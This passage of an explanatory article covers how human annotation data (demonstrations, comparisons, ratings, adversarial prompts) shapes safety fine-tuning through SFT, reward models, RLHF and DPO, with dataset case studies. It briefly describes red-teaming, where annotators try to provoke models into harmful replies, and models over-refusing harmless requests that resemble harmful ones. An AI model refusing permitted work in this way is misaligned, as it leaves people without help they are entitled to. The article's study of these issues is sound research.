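# Human-generated data for safety fine-tuning: how the choice of annotators, languages and topics shapes a model

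## What human safety data is and how it changes a model

Human safety data is the text and judgments that people produce so that a developer can train a language model to give fewer harmful answers. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining, after which it can continue text fluently but is not very useful as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gives the right name and then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Pretraining does not teach a model to stop after the answer, or to withhold the most likely continuation when it would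 help someone do harm.

Fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, does teach this. Some of its data comes from annotators, the people who write, compare or rate text for a dataset, most of them contractors. The model learns from this data, so the annotators' habits and opinions can end up in its behaviour even if nobody at the company intended it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), points out that the "human preferences" in the technical literature are these annotators' judgments, and that clients and project managers often decide which values the annotators should put first.

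### Four kinds of material

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A demonstration is an answer that an annotator writes for the model to imitate: "Never mix bleach with ammonia or with acidic cleaners, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. If you already have, leave the room and air it out." In a preference comparison, the annotator reads two candidate responses from a model and picks the better one. Here, the annotator might pick a warning like the one above over a refusal to discuss chemicals. A rating scores a single answer, so the annotator might mark the refusal "safe" but give it 2 out of 7 for quality. An adversarial prompt is a request that the annotator writes to make the model fail, such as one that poses as a chemistry teacher's worksheet and asks what quantities to mix.

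Demonstrations enter training through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model works through the annotator's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, and π for the model's probabilities. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then

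loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotator's exact words more probable. The model therefore learns wording as well as substance, so if an annotator opens every refusal with an apology, the model learns to apologise too. SFT also can't use bad answers as examples of what to avoid, because every term in the sum pulls the model towards some text. According to Lambert, SFT updates the model token by token, while preference methods work on whole answers and show the model which kinds of answer to avoid.

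### From comparisons to scores

To train on comparisons, a developer has to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

P depends only on the gap between the scores, which is r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 2.20.

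A reward model is a second network that learns to produce these scores. Developers commonly build it from the SFT model, replacing the last layer so that the output is one number instead of a next token. With σ for the function that turns a gap into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), its loss on each comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, in proportion to the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rejected answer. In the example, when the gap is 0.85, the 70 votes for A each widen it with a weight of 0.3, and the 30 votes for B each narrow it with a weight of 0.7. Both sides total 21, so the gap stops changing. Real datasets seldom have a hundred votes on one pair and often have only one, so the reward model has to estimate the split from similar pairs. The score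 is also the same whether all the annotators lean mildly towards A or two camps of 70 and 30 firmly disagree, which is a problem for the rules that combine judgments.

In the classic procedure, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the distance between the model's current probabilities and those of the SFT model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model drifts away from such answers or ends up producing only a few high-scoring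 replies.

Their own contribution was a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective just described has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score that any fine-tuned model implies for an answer: β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so that last term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), with π for the model in training and π₀ for the frozen copy of its starting point:

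loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

The loss falls as training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with each compared to its probability before training. It can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops more. Pairs the model orders wrongly have more weight in the update than pairs it already orders correctly, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the standard reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

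The formula also shows that a modest majority can change a model a lot. With β at 0.1, a model that fits the 70 to 30 split exactly has multiplied the odds of A against B by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. This is less extreme than it looks, because whole answers have minute probabilities to begin with. Over an answer of 200 tokens, it comes to about 4 per cent a token. Still, if the starting model had no strong leaning between A and B, it becomes nearly certain to favour A, even though three annotators in ten did not.

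Developers can use ratings to discard bad demonstrations, to train a classifier that recognises unsafe answers, or just to measure the finished model. Adversarial prompts can be used for safety training only once someone writes a demonstration response, or compares or rates the model's own responses. These prompts are useful because they can elicit unsafe responses. Most ordinary questions yield two harmless candidate responses, and a choice between those gives little information about safety.

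### The datasets of 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, one of two projects that set the pattern for later work. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts), training a reward model on rankings of answers (33,000 prompts), and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no annotation. To save time, annotators ranked four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

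About 40 contractors from the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI did this work after passing a screening test. The prompts they worked on were over 96 per cent English. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, the contractors spoke English, roughly half were South-East Asian and 17 per cent were from the United States, three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the wishes of "a specific group of people", mostly these contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

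Annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required working only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Safety improved less consistently. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. The instructions may be part of the reason, because annotators put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

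In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harm from open-ended conversations. For the helpfulness set, annotators asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For the harm set, they tried to provoke the model (a practice known as red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the rejected one. The core data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harm comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harm.

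The company mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of checking. Most annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and were based in the United States. Early on, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. The researchers chose which annotators to keep based on the quality and variety of their writing, and did not test their judgments.

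These data give the clearest early evidence that the choice of training data affects how a model behaves. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other, meaning that it usually preferred the reply annotators had rejected. Language models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harm, while those trained on both sets were helpful and much less harmful. Bai and colleagues also regretted having red-teaming annotators always continue with the worse reply. This made the conversations steadily worse, so the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained few examples of good behaviour. The researchers advised others to continue with the better reply instead.

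### What agreement statistics measure

If annotators disagree, the developer needs to know how much. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, misleads when one label is common, because two people who both mark nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

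Chance agreement is the agreement the two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own proportions of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators, with missing ratings and with ordered scales, where a 6 and a 7 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7.

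Kappa can be near 0.4 at quite different rates of raw agreement. If two annotators each mark half of 100 answers unsafe and agree on 70, kappa is 0.4, because chance alone would give 50 agreements. If each marks only 10 unsafe and they agree on 90, chance would give 82, and kappa is 0.44. The second pair agree more often overall, but they both flagged only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged. An alpha of 0.4 means that 60 per cent of the disagreement expected from shuffled ratings remains. Common rules of thumb place 0.4 at the border between "fair" and "moderate", and Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data below about 0.67. Those thresholds come from fields in which a right answer exists and good coders should find it. With safety judgments, a score of 0.4 can result from careless work, vague instructions or careful people who hold different values,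 and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. A pooled score can also hide groups of annotators who agree among themselves but disagree with other groups.

The two founding datasets give annotator agreement as raw percentages. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons. If chance agreement on a choice between two answers is one half, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26. The unscreened group agreed most often, which is a little surprising and suggests that a screening test alone does not ensure consistency.

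Disagreement among annotators, whatever its cause, changes how strongly a pair of responses trains the model. If half of the annotators who split 70 to 30 on the earlier pair clicked at random instead, the recorded split would become 60 to 40. The score gap would fall from 0.85 to 0.41, and the factor by which a perfectly fitted model would shift the odds would fall from about 4,800 to 58. This kind of noise weakens training without changing its direction, but enough annotators with different values can reverse the direction.

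### How people and models now share the work

A model can also compare answers in place of an annotator. The developer writes a principle, shows a model two answers, asks which fits the principle better, and records its choice as the preference. The loss stays the same. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, is named after its written list of principles, the constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, it presented this method as more transparent, because the constitution states values that human feedback sets only implicitly. OpenAI added some model-generated comparisons to GPT-4's reward model data to reduce invented facts. Chalkidis found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data of this sort. For models that reason in text before they answer, developers also use models to generate the example reasoning, so people don't have to write it.

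Human feedback is now one of several parts of fine-tuning. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides fine-tuning into SFT, preference methods, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A program can seldom check whether an answer is harmful, so safety still depends largely on human judgment, or on a model applying rules that people wrote.

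The latest documents show that both are still used. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it fine-tuned Claude Opus 4.7 to behave in line with the constitution, and lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. The system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on that model's training and tests, still has a section on crowd workers. According to the quotation in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, they contribute through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Those are comparisons, ratings and adversarial prompts, three of the four kinds of material. The fourth, demonstrations, is missing. That fits with models now writing many of the example answers, but a one-sentence summary is weak evidence for it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the training section of a later Anthropic card.

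OpenAI's account is shorter. Its 2025 document on GPT-5 mentions training the models to follow the company's safety policies, and Chalkidis found nothing on how OpenAI has hired or prepared annotators for any model since InstructGPT. None of these documents gives the proportion of judgments that came from people, and developers generally disclose little about annotation, which limits what outsiders can check. The shift to written principles does move the human choices earlier, since a few people draft the rules and a model then applies them to far more cases than annotators could read.

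## Choosing the prompts and the answers that annotators see

Someone has to choose the prompts and candidate responses before annotators can judge them. The prompts determine which situations the model is trained on, and the candidate responses limit which preferences annotators can express.

### Where the prompts come from

Developers seldom publish their own training prompts, so the best overview covers open datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 of them, published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 came from templates, which are sentences with slots for, say, a nationality or a religion. About a fifth of the datasets released since 2023 were written entirely by language models. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. Most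 of the 144 exist only for testing, so they are better evidence of what researchers consider dangerous than of what companies train on.

Hired testers, such as Anthropic's red-teaming annotators in 2022, produce a lot of dangerous requests quickly, but their prompts over-represent open malice and attacks that come to mind in a short session. The opening questions that researchers at Peking University later reused from conversations like these averaged under 14 words. A set like that lacks conversations in which the user hides a harmful purpose over many turns. It also lacks harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model trained mostly on such prompts can over-refuse, meaning it refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Testers also write about the dangers they know. The Aya red-teaming prompts, in eight languages, include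 some that are harmful only in a particular culture.

Requests from real users include, in realistic proportions, the harmless questions that testers leave out, but few real requests are dangerous. If one request in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 dangerous ones, too few to cover fraud, self-harm, weapons and a dozen other categories. The sample would also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, including people who avoid it because it handles their language badly.

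A developer can instead ask annotators to write about their own concerns. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with annotators from many countries, was collected this way. Researchers at Meta borrowed its wording for their Community Alignment dataset and asked annotators to raise something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. Annotators then care about the answers they judge. However, the resulting prompts over-represent topics that people are willing to discuss on the record, and someone who has just been invited to talk about their values is unlikely to ask for help with fraud.

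Usually only one person judges such a prompt, so it also can't show how people's judgements differ. The Meta team therefore added 1,146 ready-made prompts for many annotators to share. A model wrote them and was instructed to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation and online safety. The shared prompts are therefore useful for comparing people's preferences but contain little of what safety training most needs.

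The cheapest source of prompts is an older dataset. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 in their review took some or all of their material from earlier ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with more than 28,000 red-teaming prompts from Anthropic and one other source, kept the first question of each conversation, and added context to questions that were too short to make sense. Filtering can't add anything that the original writers left out, though, and the finished dataset had few examples of child abuse or animal abuse compared with violence.

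For a successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two language models write over three quarters of the 44,600 prompts. They gave the models guidelines and human-written examples for each of 19 harm categories, and asked for mild, moderate and severe versions. This lets the developer control how many prompts each category gets. But harms missing from the list are probably missing from the prompts too, and the prompts reflect a model's portrayal of a dangerous user.

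### Why helpfulness and harmlessness need separate labels

Most prompts in BeaverTails invite a harmful answer, which makes it unclear what "better" means. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, a precise recipe is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the less harmful one. If annotators only pick the better answer, the data doesn't record why they picked it. Two annotators can agree on how helpful and how harmful each answer is and still choose differently, because one cares more about helpfulness and the other more about harm.

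Ji and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the pair as a whole because it can be harmless even when the question sounds harmful. For example, "How do we get rid of homeless people?" is fine if the answer is about affordable housing. Annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

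The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels, 55 per cent of them "unsafe", and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Annotators agreed on the safety label 82 per cent of the time, on the more helpful answer 62 per cent and on the less harmful one 61 per cent. Corrected for chance as before, these figures give kappas of about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.22. So even with helpfulness and harmlessness ranked separately, annotators found it much harder to compare two answers than to judge whether one was safe.

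The separate labels also make a different kind of training possible. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second network, called a cost model, on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives unsafe answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below zero. Their method, Safe RLHF, then maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

where λ is a weight that can't go below zero. Training raises λ while the model's average answer counts as unsafe and lowers it once the average is safe. The developer now sets the trade-off between help and harm, which annotators would otherwise settle one pair at a time, each in their own way.

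With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model beat its starting point, the small model Alpaca-7B, in 86 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 83 per cent for harmlessness. A model trained on single, overall rankings won 65 and 69 per cent. The two models also used different training algorithms, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the labels. In another run, Ji and colleagues kept the Safe RLHF algorithm but replaced the cost model with classifiers for the 14 categories. The win rates in that run were at best 74 per cent for helpfulness and 65 per cent for harmlessness, which suggests that the algorithm alone does not explain the result and that the harmlessness rankings add something to the category labels.

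The benefit was smaller in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments. On three versions of Alpaca, Ji and colleagues found that separate labels raised the win rate for helpfulness from 81–84 per cent to 87–88 per cent. The win rate for harmlessness rose by between five and six points for two of the models and barely rose for the third. Here too, the algorithm changed along with the labels. Separate labels are still useful for understanding the data, because an answer can be harmless simply by giving the user nothing. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's comparisons, reports that a classifier marked 19 per cent of the harmless answers in BeaverTails as unhelpful.

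### Nobody can prefer an answer that was not offered

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator might pick the warmer of the two, and the data would record a preference for warmth. Because training uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, even a thousand such comparisons would contain no information about whether annotators prefer replies that draw on faith.

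*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Community Alignment, raises a concern about how developers obtain candidate responses. Developers usually run a model several times on the same prompt. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely ones. The wording varies as a result, but the answers may all express the same values.

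Zhang and colleagues compared people with models on 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Who were the Normans?" The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in all. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model. The same model wrote the other three under instructions to express different values, and the researchers picked and labelled them by hand. Two of these three were at opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced.

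Seventy per cent of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) with secular-rational ones. The other contrasts survival values (economic and physical security) with self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). An answer at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and one at the traditional or survival end 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average score of the answers they chose.

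In all five countries, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely, with a substantial share in every combination of the two dimensions. The countries looked much alike, and most of the variation was within them. In the World Values Survey, by contrast, the same dimensions separate whole countries, perhaps because its questions are about God and abortion, while the questions here were about jokes and travel.

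The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced one. GPT-4o judged the hand-labelled answers correctly 80 to 91 per cent of the time. In English, nearly every model scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

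Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers matched only 41 per cent of human preference scores. They took the lowest score that any model had on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The calculation leaves out choices of the default answer, which made up 61 per cent of choices in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. An American who usually picked the default might be content with current models and still count as unmatched because of the few prompts on which they picked something else.

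The researchers left out choices of the default answer because that answer was usually secular or self-expressive itself, so people with those values often had two options that suited them. When the researchers put these choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant part of each population still leaned towards survival values, and the traditional–secular dimension stayed balanced. The variety among people therefore looks real, but the 41 per cent is much less reliable as an estimate of how many people current models suit.

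### Asking for four different answers at once

If models rarely give traditional answers, developers can't expect to find one among four samples. With ordinary sampling, only 15 per cent of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained a survival-oriented one, averaged over the models. Changing the temperature did not reliably help.

Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to get traditional answers. If each answer has the same chance p of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which equals 15 per cent when p is about 4 per cent. At that rate, a developer who wanted a traditional answer in 60 per cent of sets would need about 23 samples per prompt, which is more than an annotator will read, and the number would be higher still if some prompts almost never produce one.

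Zhang and colleagues instead ask one model to write all four answers in a single reply, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model is less likely to repeat an answer it has already written, because that answer is part of the text it is continuing. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction doesn't name any of the four values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

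For example, four ordinary GPT-4o replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all begin with "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply defends slowing down, and another points out that chatting may be a further delay and suggests spending five minutes on the task. Models can evidently give such answers but seldom do by default.

### What the wider choice does to training

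To see whether this matters for a trained model, the team prepared three sets of candidate responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first came from ordinary sampling of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and the third came from negatively correlated sampling of the same Llama model. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional answer, and the team tested whether a model could learn that preference from the choices.

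They tried four methods on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The simplest was to put ten example prompts and chosen answers in front of each new prompt, without further training. The others were SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model. The table shows how often, in per cent, the judge preferred the adapted 70-billion-parameter model to the original on 608 held-out prompts, with 50 meaning no change. The first figure in each cell is for candidates from the 21 models and the second is for negatively correlated sampling.

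| Method | Secular-rational | Traditional | Self-expression | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50 → 56 | 52 → 59 | 56 → 86 | 52 → 53 |
| SFT | 51 → 55 | 54 → 71 | 54 → 70 | 60 → 78 |
| DPO | 52 → 64 | 53 → 82 | 62 → 87 | 60 → 85 |
| GRPO | 50 → 55 | 59 → 79 | 50 → 64 | 62 → 88 |

With ordinary candidate answers, even from 21 different models, the methods barely changed the model in most cases. Using candidates from a single model asked for diverse answers improved the model's results in every case, though the gain for survival values with examples in the prompt is within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues describe the new win rates for the fine-tuned models as around 70 to 90 per cent, which overstates the results for secular-rational values. For the smaller model, the win rate for survival values with examples in the prompt was lower with the diverse candidates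 (43 per cent) than with the 21 models' candidates (49 per cent).

The GRPO row is also an uneven comparison. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO runs on the ordinary candidates broke down, and some models answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with a stronger penalty, often at least four times as strong as the one for the diverse candidates, but a stronger penalty also limits how much the model can learn. The SFT and DPO results are therefore better evidence.

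The team then used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66 per cent are in languages other than English. Each conversation runs for two to four turns. In the first turn, annotators choose among three diverse answers and one default answer, and in later turns all four are diverse. The team told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on a single prompt differ.

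### How far the argument reaches

The claim that ordinary sampling loses information is the stronger half of the argument. One important preference that training can't recover is enough to support it, and the study found such preferences on two well-known dimensions. Flaws in the judge matter little here, because the same judge picked the answers for training and graded the result. Models failed to learn its preferences from ordinary candidates and learned them much better from diverse ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite some independent support from Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 real open-ended prompts, on which different models again gave remarkably similar answers. Both results concern models from 2025 and earlier (the 21 included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and newer ones may behave differently.

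The positive half is weaker, as the researchers say. They tested only two value dimensions, and the instruction to represent diverse values may suit these better than, say, preferences about tone or level of detail. Even with the new technique, nearly half the sets had no survival-oriented answer. The win rates measure agreement with GPT-4o, so they don't show that real users would be happier. In this experiment, GPT-4o's judgments on the survival dimension matched hand-made labels 78 per cent of the time. The survey's everyday prompts are also very different from requests about weapons or self-harm, where a developer may not want the model to reflect every preference in the population.

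### Could wider choice bring in unsafe or false answers?

It could, and the study did not measure how often. An unsafe candidate response becomes a problem when an annotator prefers it. More than half the answers in BeaverTails are unsafe, but they are useful there because the annotators label them as unsafe and rank them below the safe ones. The instructions for Community Alignment asked only for personal opinion and had no rule against preferring an unsafe answer. If an annotator prefers a reply that tells them to trust a family remedy and skip the doctor, SFT and DPO will both make such replies more likely.

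False claims are harder to catch, because an answer written to express a value tends to include facts that support it. Zhang and colleagues print their fine-tuned models' replies to a question about whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. After the smaller model was trained with DPO towards secular-rational values on the 21 models' candidates, its reply was that the health effects of genetically modified food are still debated. After training on the diverse candidates, its reply was that the scientific consensus on safety is clear, which is closer to the evidence. But that reply also described genetic modification as a natural process that has gone on in the wild for millions of years, which blurs the difference between natural gene transfer and laboratory engineering. The researchers deliberately trained these models towards a single value and don't recommend deploying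 them, but an annotator who likes the confident tone could easily reward both claims.

A developer could combine the two approaches in this section by generating diverse candidate responses, having annotators label each one for safety as in BeaverTails, checking its factual claims, and then asking people which of the remaining answers they prefer. None of the experiments described here tested that combination. It would cost more per prompt, and it would still depend on who decides that an answer is unsafe. If people with similar values wrote the filter, it could remove the answers that the wider sampling was meant to add.

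## Writing the instructions and controlling quality

A developer can write a detailed safety policy for annotators to apply, or instruct them to judge for themselves what counts as an unsafe answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They argue that a developer should choose one before collecting data, because the two kinds of data have different uses.

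### One standard or many opinions

Prescriptive data suits a model that has to follow the same rule everywhere. A company that bans instructions for making weapons doesn't want the ban to depend on which annotator labeled an example. When annotators disagree under prescriptive instructions, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, so agreement is a useful though noisy measure of quality. Written rules also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. But prescriptive labels can't show what people generally consider harmful, because the annotators have set their own opinions aside. Rules also can't cover every case, and annotators use their own judgment for the rest.

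Descriptive data works like an opinion survey. Developers can use it to find out which answers divide people, to train a model that predicts how different people would judge an answer, or to estimate how acceptable a model's behaviour would be to its users. It is a poor basis for training a model to follow a policy fixed in advance. Agreement between annotators does not measure the quality of descriptive data, and reducing the labels to a majority verdict discards the differences the survey was meant to record. Surveys also need many people. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples.

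In one experiment, 60 annotators were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Annotators in the first group agreed 74 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.20 (in the version for more than two people). With detailed guidelines, agreement was 94 per cent and kappa 0.78. With the short definition, the figures were 73 per cent and 0.15, no better than when annotators gave their personal opinions.

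The result for the short definition matters most in practice because it suggests that annotators given only a sentence or two of policy still rely on their own views. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) criticizes existing datasets for the same problem, since many need consistent labels but use definitions that leave room for opinion. Anthropic's 2022 harm comparisons, which left the meaning of "harmful" to annotators, had a similar mismatch. The experiment has limits, though, because annotators can agree closely on a bad rule, and it is easier to write rules for short posts than for a model's long answers.

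### Three reasons for one disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Harvard University, distinguishes three causes of disagreement: a misunderstood task, an ambiguous safety policy, and differing values. Each needs a different remedy, as an invented example shows. A teacher pastes a pupil's message containing a slur into a chatbot and asks why the word hurts. The chatbot quotes the word once and explains its history. The safety policy bans "offensive language" and tells annotators to label only the chatbot's answer. Seven annotators mark the answer safe, while Anna, Ben and Carla mark it unsafe.

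Anna misunderstood the task and was reacting to the pupil's message. She needs a clearer instruction, a worked example and perhaps a test before she continues. Changing the policy would not help her.

Ben labelled the right text, but he took "offensive language" to include quotations. The policy allows that reading, so the developer should rewrite the rule and then have annotators relabel the affected items. The new rule could, for example, permit an answer to quote a slur to explain it.

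Carla understands the new rule but still thinks a chatbot should never print the word, because it will hurt some readers whatever the purpose. More training would only teach her to keep that view to herself. The developer has to decide, preferably after talking to the people the word targets, whether to change the policy or openly overrule her. Carla should follow the rule and record her objection separately if the instructions are prescriptive, but if they are descriptive, her "unsafe" is a correct answer.

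A majority vote would record "safe" in each case and hide all three problems. Resolving an ambiguity can also require a value judgement. When the developer rewrote the rule for Ben, it put teaching above the risk of offence, which is a moral choice. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making that principle precise requires deciding whose idea of equality counts.

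A developer can find out why annotators disagree by asking them. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 637 annotators judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, for bias, violence and sexual content, and could explain their ratings in an optional comment box. Some comments gave reasons that none of the categories covered, such as distorted faces or a picture that didn't match its prompt. One annotator found an image of red paint scary because most people would take the paint for blood. But only 17 per cent of ratings came with a comment, and a third of the annotators never left one. Oesterling and colleagues also point out, citing research in psychology, that people are often wrong about how they reached a decision.

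### Working out an annotator's rules from their labels

Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer the rules from the labels alone. Their Annotator Policy Model (APM) is a small statistical model of one annotator, simple enough for a person to read.

The researchers first needed a vocabulary of safety concepts. GPT-4o listed every safety-relevant word or phrase in the BeaverTails texts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest, and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". The final list had 483 concepts. A second model then measured how close each text was in meaning to each concept. The closest concepts, about ten per text, got a 1 and the rest got a 0. These features record only what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so any difference between two APMs should come from the annotators.

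The last step is to fit a formula to each annotator's labels. In one version, a logistic model, the predicted chance that the annotator marks a text unsafe is

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃)

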